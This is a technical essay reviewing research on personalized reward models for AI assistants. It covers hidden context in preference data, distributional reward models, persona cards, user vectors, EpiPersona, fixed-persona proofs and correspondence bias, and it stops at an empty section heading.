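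A single reward model for all users has a further problem, even if every situation is well represented. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover expected utility from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. To adapt their proof to jokes, suppose a joke makes a reply 3 points better in half of all conversations and 1 point worse in the other half, for an average gain of 1. Then suppose instead that it makes the reply 1 point better in half of conversations and 3 points worse in the rest, for an average loss of 1. People choose the joke exactly half the time in both cases, so the data are identical, but the model should favor the joke only in the first case.

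Richer data can contain some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but that two per person can under mild conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using how long people take to choose, since a quick choice can indicate a strong preference. Situations could make this signal misleading, because a rushed user probably chooses quickly whether or not they care about the difference.

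### Measuring how much judgments vary

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. In one version the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is

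P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is not uncertainty from having too little data, so it does not disappear as the dataset grows.

A summary figure, r², gives the share of variation in value that the visible text accounts for:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within replies)

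In the example of short, medium and long replies, the true values have means of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the variance of these means is 0.042. Within each length, the variance is 0.24 for short and long replies and 0 for medium ones, for an average of 0.16. The r² is therefore 0.21, and the remaining 79% of the variation comes from whether the user is rushed.

In the experiments, r² fell when the researchers mixed data with different criteria:

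| Training data | r², normal version | r², ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | .89 | .63 |
| Harmlessness only | .77 | .53 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | .53 | .41 |

The method detected the mixture without labels for the criterion. But an r² means little on its own, since .53 came from mixed data in one version and from a single criterion in the other. A developer would have to compare datasets using the same version.

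The method can also identify individual replies that people disagree about, which ordinary reward models do badly. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on majority ratings from 1 to 5. It scored two replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. Their distributional model was better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, improving AUC by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

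Developers can use the spread to make an assistant more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each with a safe and a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The ten-score model preferred it 32.1% of the time when replies were compared by their mean scores, but only 13.4% when they were compared by a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

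If the estimated spreads are right, this caution would favor the medium-length reply because it is never bad for anyone, and in the example that is the best single choice. But a cautious assistant would also choose a reply worth 0.4 to everyone over one worth 1 to most people and 0 to a few. It would still give Ana replies of the same length during an outage and in the evening. The assistant can tell from the spread that judgments of a short reply vary, but not whether they vary with the person, the situation or chance, so it cannot tell when to write one.

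Even the estimated spread can be wrong, because the same situation affects the values of both replies, while the formula treats them as independent. In the example, short replies are worth 1 exactly when long ones are worth 0, and short beats medium, medium beats long and short beats long, each 60% of the time. The formula can match these three figures almost perfectly if only long replies vary in value, or only short ones. With the true pattern, in which short and long vary equally and medium not at all, it can match the first two figures but then predicts 64% for the third.

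A real dataset contains many more replies, which may rule out some of the wrong solutions. In a synthetic test where a hidden factor affected only some options, Siththaranjan and colleagues' models correctly gave those options the widest ranges.

### Language models and six user profiles

An obvious remedy is to describe the missing situation to the model. Harry and colleagues used their Reddit data to test how existing models respond to such descriptions. They grouped the posts into six types, including "Distressed-Vulnerable" and "Driven-Assertive", chose a real profile to represent each type, and turned it into a card describing personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They then selected 77 questions from opinion surveys and 50 personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend about their behavior.

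In the first test, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered every question with each of the six cards and once without a card, for 2,667 replies in total. Harry and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was .77 for Llama, .82 for GPT-4o and .85 for Qwen. Replies with a card differed from replies without one by .19 to .22, about the same amount for all six profiles. Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind" because they conclude that the models respond to the presence of a profile but barely adapt to its content.

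The test does not really support this conclusion about assistants, because it measures acting. The instructions told each model that it *was* the person on the card and should answer authentically as that person. Llama, playing an anxious person, replied to a question about military strength with distress, including the line "I worry about what might happen". An assistant talking to an anxious person might instead try to reassure them.

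The numbers are also an ambiguous measure of acting, because six replies can all be equally far from the neutral one and still differ from one another. The most similar pairs of profiles had a similarity of .82 to .83, so even their replies differed by .17 or .18, nearly as much as they differed from the neutral reply. Some of that difference could be random variation between runs, but Harry and colleagues report no comparison of repeated replies to the same card. All three models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

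The second test is closer to the use of a reward model. GPT-4o answered each question without a card, and three reward models scored the same answer seven times, once without a card and once after each of the six. This time the text did present the card as a description of the user. The table gives the change in score relative to no card, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*):

| User described as | Skywork | DeBERTa | ArmoRM |
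|---|---|---|---|
| Driven | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Supportive | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| Risk-seeking | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
| Distressed | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Self-actualized | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |

ArmoRM gave the same answers higher scores when the user was distressed, while the other two reward models gave them lower scores. Harry and colleagues argue that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

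Most of the effect, however, comes from having a card at all. Skywork's scores fell by between 1.02 and 1.12 for every profile, so the drop for distressed users was hardly larger than for anyone else. ArmoRM's score changes differed more between profiles, but its scores rose slightly more for self-actualized users than for distressed ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that predicted choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so the size of the shift may not matter either. If a card lowers a reassuring reply from 3 to 1.9 and a brisk one from 2 to 0.9, the reassuring reply is as likely to be chosen as before. The shift cancels in the same way in the idealized formula for training, because each reply is compared only with other replies to the same prompt. ArmoRM and Skywork could therefore shift scores in opposite directions and still teach an assistant the same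 behavior. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so their data cannot show whether the two models would teach the same behavior.

### Should a reward ignore the user's state?

Harry and colleagues judge the reward models by what they call state-invariance, the rule that the same reply to the same question should get the same score whoever the user is. They compare this to evaluating teachers, who should not get lower ratings for having struggling students. They also want assistants to adapt their replies to the user's state. These two demands conflict if the reward is supposed to teach assistants to adapt.

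Suppose the reassuring reply scores 3 and the brisk one scores 2 for every user. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of reassuring over brisk by e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, for distressed and driven users alike. If the original model already treated the two groups differently, some of that difference may survive, but the reward adds nothing to it. Likewise, an assistant cannot learn to write short replies only for people in a hurry from a reward that gives short replies the same score for everyone.

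Harry and colleagues' own materials also contradict the rule. They wrote the 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate reply would depend on the user's psychology. They describe distressed users as benefiting more from gentle guidance than from direct steps, and driven users as benefiting from direct, efficient advice. If that is correct, the same brisk reply is better for a driven user than for a distressed one, and a good reward model should score it differently for each. The scores did vary more with the profile on the dilemmas than on the survey questions, but Harry and colleagues count this as a larger violation.

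The rule does guard against a real danger. A reward model could learn from a label such as "distressed" to favor vague or patronizing replies, and an anxious user with a broken server may still want exact steps. For qualities such as factual accuracy, invariance seems right. For tone and length, it would be enough to require that the user's state not make scores higher or lower overall:

| User | Reassuring reply | Brisk reply | Average |
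|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Driven | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

These scores favor neither user on average, and an assistant trained on them learns to treat the two differently. The scores still break Harry and colleagues' rule, because each reply's score depends on the user.

Testing for this pattern would require only a small extension of the experiment. Each reward model would score a reassuring and a brisk reply to each of the 127 questions under all seven conditions, which comes to 1,778 scores per model. Researchers could then see whether the higher-scoring reply changes with the profile. To find out whether it changes in the right direction, they would also have to ask people who are actually distressed or in a hurry which reply they prefer.

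## Reward models that represent user and situation separately

An assistant can learn to write Ana short replies during an outage and long ones in the evening only if its reward depends on both Ana and her situation. A standard reward model receives information about neither, so researchers have built some models that also take a description of the situation and others that also take a vector representing the user. EpiPersona, a 2026 system, combines a user's past choices with the current conversation.

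### A reward that depends on intent

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, start from the user's *intent*, which includes whatever the prompt leaves out. The utility of a reply, u(i, y), depends on both the intent *i* and the reply *y*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in utility into choice probabilities. Someone who asks "how do I restart nginx?" may have a broken server or an exam next week, and an annotator comparing two replies has to guess which.

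A *context* is extra information that narrows down the intent, such as "the user's site is down". Pitis and colleagues define the utility of a reply to a prompt as its average utility across possible contexts, weighted by how likely each context is given the prompt. (Ordinary training doesn't aim for this average, because it ranks replies by Borda count.) Their approach first identifies the context, then scores each reply for that prompt and context.

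Each step can go wrong. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two replies and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. Δ_z and Δ̂_z are the same quantities within context *z*, p(z) is the probability of that context given the prompt, and p̂(z) is the model's estimate of that probability. Then:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum with Δ_z − Δ̂_z is the prediction error, which measures how inaccurately the model compares the replies given the context. The sum with p(z) − p̂(z) is the inference error, which measures how inaccurately the model estimates what the context is.

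Suppose 30% of people who ask about nginx have an outage and 70% are studying. A short reply is 2 points better than a long one in an outage and 2 points worse for study, so Δ = 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8. A model predicts a 1.5-point advantage for the short reply in an outage, predicts the correct difference for study, and assigns each context a probability of 0.5. Its estimate is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which is off by 0.55. The prediction error is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the inference error is 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the bound is 0.85. The actual error is smaller because the two errors partly cancel.

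If there is one true context *c* and the model settles on a single guess *ĉ*, the bound becomes:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The last term is zero if the wrong context would lead to the same comparison as the right one. Mistaking Ana's outage for an evening of study does no harm when the assistant is deciding how many jokes to make, because she wants equally few in both, but it does a lot of harm when deciding how much to write.

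The bound does not guarantee that splitting the problem helps. A more detailed context makes the replies easier to compare but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the user prefers the short reply", which makes the comparison trivial and leaves the entire problem to inference. The bound does imply that if a model compares replies well in a known context, the remaining problem is to infer the context. Developers might then gain more by paying annotators to describe situations than to rank replies to ambiguous prompts.

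*A-IPO* (2025) contains a related lemma that access to the intent never raises the lowest achievable error. The best possible predictor can always ignore an input, although a trained model may not manage to. Access to the intent may not lower the error either. An intent inferred from the prompt alone adds no information to the prompt, so evidence of Ana's outage has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier message.

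### Comparisons that reverse with the context

To test whether models can use a known context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 comparisons in which changing the context reverses which reply is preferred. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply covers nutrition and the history of the dish, and the second covers its effect on the food industry. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student entering a business competition. The context is either a scenario like these or a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact". People checked 100 samples of each kind and agreed with the labels for 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios.

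Every model scores about 50% without the context, because each reply is the right choice equally often. Any score above that must come from using the context.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same Mistral model, trained on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

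The trained model's scores on criteria and scenarios overstate its ability because its training data came from the same generator as those test sets. Multifaceted Bench is a better test because another team built it and the model did not train on it. The gain there is still 11 points.

Models without this training sometimes ignored the context completely. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate poor replies higher, which should have reversed most of their choices. On one dataset, Llama 3 Instruct (8B) still preferred the normally better reply 86.5% of the time. The model trained on reversals did so 29.3% of the time, but on votes from Chatbot Arena the figure was 51.8%, so it did not always follow the instruction either.

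The Arena votes also suggest which error matters more in practice. The trained model predicted 77.2% of them without any context, 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two replies, and 90.9% with a context that GPT-4 wrote after seeing which reply the user had chosen. The last figure is not a fair test of prediction, because the context can reveal the user's choice. But a realistic guess added less than one percentage point, which suggests that inferring the context is the harder step.

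### A profile from 32 choices

Writing a separate context for every prompt takes a lot of work, so Pitis and colleagues also tried using one profile for all of a user's prompts. They generated five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo 2 to 32 of a user's choices and had it write a profile that would explain them. The table shows how often the trained reward model, given that profile, predicted the user's other choices.

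| | No profile | 2 choices | 8 choices | 32 choices | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| User 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 choices provide 85% of the benefit of knowing the true profile, and Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 are enough for most of that benefit. But for the fifth user, even that many provide only about half.

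Real users would probably need to make more choices, because GPT-4 Turbo both made the simulated users' choices and inferred the profiles from them, and it presumably interprets its own choices better than a person's. Each simulated user also follows one profile on every prompt, so its preferences are stable by design. If Ana made 32 choices during one outage, the same method would accurately describe her preferences when she is in a hurry, which may differ from her usual ones.

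Later work has made the context input more flexible and tested it more strictly. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes any written principle along with the prompt and the replies, so a developer could specify "prefer brief replies" for an outage without retraining. *MiCRo* (2025) combines a mixture of reward functions with a router that takes the context into account, and uses the reversal data as a test. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models given full descriptions of a user's values and preferred style chose correctly in at most 75% of comparisons, although the comparisons were selected so that a model with the relevant context could get all of them right.

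*CUPID* (2025) tests the inference step with 756 histories of users whose preferences change with the context. Ten language models had to work out from earlier sessions which preference applied to a new request. Fewer than half of the preferences they inferred were correct, and they found less than 65% of the ones that applied.

### One vector for each user

Another approach turns a user's choices directly into numbers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, feed a few comparisons by one user into an encoder. The encoder outputs a normal distribution over a vector *z*, which stands for the hidden context behind those choices. The reward model then receives an embedding of a new prompt and reply together with a *z* drawn from this distribution, and outputs a score. Training maximizes

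average log P(the user's choices | z) − β × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal)

where KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing individual choices.

Poddar and colleagues tested this on two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful reply and one who always chose the more honest reply. They removed the pairs of replies on which the two users agreed. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 was then 50% accurate, and variational preference learning was 75% accurate. With four such users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

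The simulated users never change their criterion, so the test cannot show whether *z* represents a trait. With a real user, *z* summarizes whatever the supplied choices have in common, whether that is a trait or a situation.

Other methods have the same limitation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method called LoRe, which writes a user's reward as

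r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ · V · w_u

The embedding e(x, y) represents the prompt and reply, V contains a few reward directions that all users share, and w_u records how much user *u* cares about each. Because the embedding includes the prompt, the reward can depend on a situation that the prompt mentions. But w_u stays the same in every situation, and the formula doesn't separate what Ana always cares about from what she cared about when she made her choices.

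The reward model may also fail to use the user vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this could happen in variational preference learning because a strong reward model can fit the data fairly well from the prompt and reply alone. They tested for this collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of a user's comparisons to create an opposite user. The average of *z* changed sign in a working model but stayed the same in a collapsed one, which showed that the collapsed model's vector contained nothing about the user's preferences. To prevent collapse, they add a penalty during training when opposite users don't get opposite vectors.

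Many personalized reward models read the user's past comparisons as part of the prompt instead of using a vector. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on those comparisons. Only 14% of the models' initially correct predictions changed, even though the history now described someone with the opposite taste. The models did use the history, since it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before.

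Their alternative stores each past choice as a small change to the model's weights:

W_new = W_old + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here η is a step size, *v* is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the score, and the two *k* vectors represent the replies. Swapping the replies reverses the change, so the direction of the preference always affects the weights. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best earlier methods. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), however, found in theory and synthetic tests that a model could not adapt to new preferences from examples in its input if those examples contained only choices. Adding response times made adaptation possible.

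### EpiPersona

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, address the confusion of trait and situation directly. They use "episode" for a conversation in which a user chooses between replies. EpiPersona receives the user's choices from earlier episodes and the current conversation, and processes them in three steps:

1. A language model reads each past choice with an instruction to infer the stable preference behind it. The system keeps the result as a vector, not as text.
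2. The system compresses these vectors and replaces each result with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that all users share. The codebook has 256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Arena.
3. Another network combines the user's entries with the current episode. One version writes a description of what the user wants now, which a separate language model uses to judge two replies. The other version outputs a score for each reply.

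The codebook is meant to leave out the details of any one conversation because a small shared list has no room for them. Someone who wants a direct answer about work and someone who wants one about shopping might both get an entry for efficiency. But an entry could just as easily represent a temporary state, such as being in a hurry. CLSR, the recommender described earlier, had separate training targets for long-term and recent interests. EpiPersona's codebook training only keeps vectors close to their entries and encourages the system to use many entries, and neither objective tests whether a user gets the same entry in another situation.

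The labels have a similar weakness. For the version that writes descriptions, a language model produced the training examples by listing "stable" and "dynamic" preferences from single choices. Its instructions define personality, values and identity as stable, and style and intent as dynamic, so Ana's constant dislike of jokes would count as dynamic. A single choice could not show that her dislike is stable, but the label should still depend on data rather than on a definition.

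Zhang and colleagues tested EpiPersona on users and conversations not in the training data. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals. The first four rows use a language model as judge and the last four use reward scores.

| Test | No user information | Best other personalized method | EpiPersona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, GPT-OSS-120B | 56.30 ± 1.26% | 57.48 ± 1.28% | 59.38 ± 1.25% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.3-70B | 55.90 ± 1.22% | 58.40 ± 1.12% | 59.15 ± 1.30% |
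| Arena, GPT-OSS-120B | 64.36 ± 3.91% | 64.89 ± 4.11% | 66.07 ± 3.98% |
| Arena, Llama-3.3-70B | 64.18 ± 3.91% | 64.39 ± 3.93% | 65.01 ± 3.90% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-3B | 56.58 ± 1.47% | 58.26 ± 1.75% | 60.23 ± 1.76% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.11 ± 1.55% | 58.23 ± 1.75% | 58.54 ± 1.76% |
| Arena, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.94 ± 5.31% | 56.79 ± 5.63% | 59.57 ± 5.67% |
| Arena, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.06 ± 5.42% | 56.69 ± 4.05% | 57.45 ± 5.12% |

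EpiPersona comes first in every row, but its interval always overlaps with the next-best method's. In both PRISM rows with reward scores, the next-best method is variational preference learning. The test sets contain 3,033 pairs from PRISM and 284 from Arena, where a lead of 1.7 points amounts to five pairs.

The intervals in the judge rows also look too narrow. With 3,033 pairs and an accuracy of 59%, the standard formula gives ±1.75 points. The published ±1.25 would be right for about twice as many judgments, as if each pair had been judged in both orders and counted twice. Even with the wider interval, a three-point lead on PRISM over a judge with no user information is unlikely to be due to chance.

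### What an accuracy near 60% can show

On PRISM, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the GPT-OSS judge gets 56.3% without knowing anything about the user. About two thirds of EpiPersona's 9.4-point lead over guessing therefore requires no personal information. Reward models also reach 70 to 75% with no user profile in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), because an individual often wants what nearly everyone wants. In *P-GenRM* (2026), giving a judge a persona raised its accuracy only from 62.42% to 64.02%.

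Even a good method can have low accuracy, because users are inconsistent. In the earlier small retest, people repeated only 68% of their choices. If someone picks a given reply 80% of the time, they will repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect model of that person would predict only 80% of their choices.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from comparing familiar and unfamiliar episodes. They used embeddings to measure how similar each test conversation was to the user's earlier ones. EpiPersona's accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower when similarity was low than when it was high. For two methods that write a persona as text, accuracy fell by 17.8 and 14.4 points. A method that had captured lasting traits should lose little accuracy when the topic changes.

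But a method that ignored the user would also lose little, since it never depended on the user's history. Part of EpiPersona's advantage could come from having learned what people in general prefer, and the published comparison does not include a judge without user information. Similar text can also come from different situations. Ana wants 50 words when she asks about nginx during an outage and 400 when she asks while studying, yet the two questions would count as highly similar episodes.

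So the results show only that EpiPersona's combination of past choices and current conversation predicts somewhat better than the alternatives, not that it separated trait from situation. Removing the codebook lowered accuracy on PRISM from 59.38% to 57.56%, so the codebook probably helps, whatever its entries represent. A direct test would be to build two personas for each user, one from urgent conversations and one from leisurely ones, and check whether they contain the same entries. Reversing the labels on past choices, as Wang and colleagues did, would also show whether the personas reflect what users chose or only what they talked about.

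### A proof about fixed personas

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no fixed persona can reproduce how a particular person responds to context. They study synthetic populations, in which language models act as people so that companies can test surveys or products. Their proof makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it also applies to a reward model that receives a fixed description of the user and the current situation.

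They divide the interaction from the equation for Ana and Ben into two parts:

interaction = m + Δ

Here *m* is the typical response of people of the same type and demographics, and Δ is now the part specific to the individual. Suppose anxious people generally want much shorter replies during an outage, and Ana wants even shorter ones than other people like her. The general preference is part of *m*, and only Ana's difference from the group is part of Δ.

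The proof rests on two main assumptions:

- **Key Assumption:** once we know the person's type and demographics, the persona contains no further information about Δ.
- **Context Exogeneity Assumption:** once we know the same things, the situation in which we observe the person contains no information about Δ either.

It also requires that the persona and the situation be independent of each other, given the person's type, demographics and Δ. A simulated response depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise, none of which contains information about Δ. The simulated interaction therefore cannot correlate with Δ, however capable the model is, and any resemblance to the real person's interaction must come from *m*.

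The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the Key Assumption. A model cannot recover information about Ana that nobody gave it, so even a larger model could not deduce her individual reactions from her age, job and Big Five scores. But it does not follow that the persona must change with the situation.

### A persona written as if-then rules

A persona for Ana could read, "In a server outage, she wants 50 words. When she studies in the evening, she wants 400." The text never changes, so it is a fixed persona by Harry and Feng's definition. A model given this persona and told there is an outage can answer 50. With a similar persona for Ben, it reproduces all four numbers in the original table, including the interactions of −50 and +50. If those interactions are specific to the two users, the covariance between the simulated interaction and Δ is 2,500 instead of zero.

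The result doesn't apply to the if-then persona, which contains information that the Key Assumption excludes. Harry and Feng acknowledge that a persona built from someone's own responses across contexts would violate the assumption. They nevertheless write in their abstract that the limit holds "no matter how detailed the personas", which is true only if the details are uninformative about Δ. A questionnaire about general traits may meet that condition, but a record of what Ana wanted in several outages and several evenings is informative about Δ.

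Harry and Feng propose a different design, in which each person has a set of identities, such as parent or employee. A rule selects one for the current situation, and the language model acts it out. But each person's identities are fixed, and the rule uses only the person's stable attributes and the situation. Together, the attributes and identities amount to one long fixed persona. If they contain no information about Δ, the same proof applies. The new design can therefore do better only if someone adds individual if-then information, which would also improve an ordinary persona.

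Their extension to cases where the assumptions hold only approximately is weaker than it sounds. If the persona and the situation reveal at most ε₁ and ε₂ about Δ, then:

|covariance| ≤ 4M² · √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

where M is the largest possible size of the simulated interaction and of Δ. Suppose M is 2 and both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, so that their covariance cannot exceed 1 anyway. A total leak of 0.01 nats, a very small amount of information, gives a limit of 16 × √0.005 = 1.13, which excludes nothing. The actual covariance may be far lower, but the formula does not establish that.

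### Two experiments with simulated people

Harry and Feng tested their design on the Reddit data that Harry and colleagues had collected. This time they used a corrected ICC, which averaged .013 across the Big Five and was −.007 for neuroticism. This supports the earlier suspicion that chance produced most of the original average of .27.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then simulated the users under three conditions. It received a fixed persona in the first, the same persona and a mention of the context in the second, and an identity selected for the context in the third.

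| | Real users | Fixed persona | Persona and context | Selected identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ICC | .013 | .909 | .799 | .285 |
| Correlation with Δ | | .026 | .025 | .004 |

The fixed personas made people far too consistent. The selected identities came closer to the real ICC but matched it well only for extraversion, where their ICC was .023 and the real one was .019. For agreeableness, their ICC was .574 and the real one was .009.

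The correlations with Δ are close to zero for all three designs, and the test could not reliably detect any below about .04. Harry and Feng interpret the fixed-persona result as what the proof predicts. That result is weak support, because these data cannot separate Δ from measurement error, and even an accurate simulation might have shown little correlation.

The other experiment tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. Each person saw an advertisement with one of four themes and gave it three ratings, such as how appealing it was. Compared with people who had neutral feelings about the healthcare system, those who trusted it and those who distrusted it both responded less favorably to a theme about managing blood pressure on all three ratings, for a total of six negative effects.

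With 6,632 simulated people, the fixed persona matched the direction of five of the six. With one added sentence about the theme, it matched none. The selected identities matched two, while guessing would match three on average. The selected identities did reproduce the general effect of trust, with average appeal rising from 2.41 among distrustful people to 3.42 among trusting ones. They missed the interaction because the rule made distrust equally likely to activate a skeptical identity for every theme.

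Each person in the survey saw only one advertisement, so this experiment could not test the proof's claim about individuals. Neither experiment included a persona written as if-then rules. Testing such a persona would require repeated observations, like those in the study proposed earlier. The rules would be written from some occasions and tested on the others.

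## Inferring a lasting preference from a few conversations

An if-then persona is only as accurate as its rules, and an assistant often has to write them after a handful of conversations. Once Ana's server is running again, the assistant has to decide whether she always wants 50-word answers, whether most people want them during an outage, or whether Ana in particular wants them during outages. People face the same kind of question when they explain someone's behavior, and they tend to give too much weight to the person's traits and too little to the situation.

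### Correspondence bias

In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) describe a tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behavior that the situation fully explains. In the classic 1967 experiment, Ned Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some readers that the writer had chosen a side and others that a debate coach had assigned it. An assigned essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, because the assignment is enough to explain it. Readers still inferred that the writers of assigned essays partly believed what they had written, though they attributed much stronger views to writers who had chosen their side.

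The readers broke what psychologists call the discounting principle: do not attribute an act to a disposition if the situation would have produced it anyway. Gilbert and Malone distinguish four causes of the bias, each of which has a possible counterpart in an assistant:

| Cause | In people | Possible counterpart in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The observer does not know about the situation | Ana never mentions the outage |
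| Unrealistic expectations | The observer misjudges how most people would act in it | The assistant underestimates how much an outage shortens the replies everyone wants |
| Inflated categorization | Knowing the situation makes the behavior look more extreme | "Just the command, please" looks angry because there is an outage |
| Incomplete correction | The observer infers a trait first and fails to adjust for the situation | The assistant stores "prefers short answers" and never revisits it |

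Observers may not fully correct for a person's situation even when they have the relevant facts in mind. In a 1988 experiment, people watched a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics she was discussing. Some of the topics, such as her sexual fantasies, would make almost anyone nervous. Viewers who had to memorize the topics nevertheless failed to take them into account and judged her to be an anxious person.

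The right-hand column of the table is only an analogy. An assistant may store a wrong claim for reasons unrelated to human psychology, such as an instruction to write down every like and dislike. Two studies have tested attribution in language models, but they do not settle whether the analogy holds, because neither looked at what assistants store about their users. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares how models explain a controversial action when they play the person who did it and when they play an observer. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) finds that larger models preferred internal causes when explaining people's successes and failures, while smaller ones relied more on external causes such as luck.

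The bias is also sometimes harmless. Gilbert and Malone describe a night manager whose shop would make anyone distrustful. A customer who calls the manager a distrustful person is wrong, but will predict the manager's behavior well if they only meet in the shop. Discounting can also go too far, because people partly choose their situations. If Ana took an on-call job because she likes quick decisions, the frequent outages she handles are evidence about her.

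### Ben and the jokes

A cautious assistant would compare each user with other people in the same situation. It could then predict what the user wants on a new occasion like this:

prediction = typical preference in the new situation + w × user's average deviation

A deviation is what the user wanted minus what people typically want in that situation. The weight *w* shrinks the average deviation toward zero when the assistant has little data on the user. If each past conversation comes from a different kind of situation, *w* equals the reliability that the Spearman-Brown formula gives for that number of conversations.

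Suppose Ben dislikes jokes, unlike in the earlier example. In every conversation so far, he has wanted two fewer jokes per ten replies than other people in his situation. The person variance is 1, and the interaction and error variances add up to 3, so the person accounts for a quarter of the variance in deviations. Ben now wants help planning a holiday, for which the typical user would like four jokes in ten replies.

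| Conversations seen | Weight | Predicted jokes | Expected squared error with shrinkage | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 3 | .50 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | .77 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The errors are for the estimate of a user's lasting deviation, averaged over many users. An assistant that remembered nothing would assume a deviation of zero and have an expected error of 1. Taking a single conversation at face value therefore gives three times the error of forgetting it. The two errors are equal after three conversations, and remembering without shrinkage helps only after that. Shrinkage gives a smaller error than either, however many conversations there are.

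These weights assume that Ben's conversations come from different situations. Suppose all ten were evening study sessions, and that the variance of 3 consists of 1 for interaction and 2 for error. His average deviation then includes his general dislike of jokes and whatever is specific to studying. For another study session, the right weight is the variance of those two parts divided by the total variance of the average, (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2/10) = .91. For the holiday, only the general dislike counts, so the weight is 1 / 2.2 = .45, and even a thousand study sessions could not raise it above .50. The assistant should be more confident that Ben dislikes jokes while studying than that he dislikes them in general.

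Some conversations should not count at all toward an estimate of a user's lasting preferences. Nobody wants jokes in a letter of condolence, so the assistant learns nothing about Ben's taste in jokes when he asks for none there. It should not conclude that his taste is typical because his deviation from other users is zero in this case.

Developers would have to estimate the variances and the typical preferences from many users, which would take a study like the one proposed earlier. Ben can also tell the assistant directly that he never wants jokes. That is stronger evidence than one joke he disliked, although people don't always describe their own preferences accurately.

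### Eight past sessions and a new request

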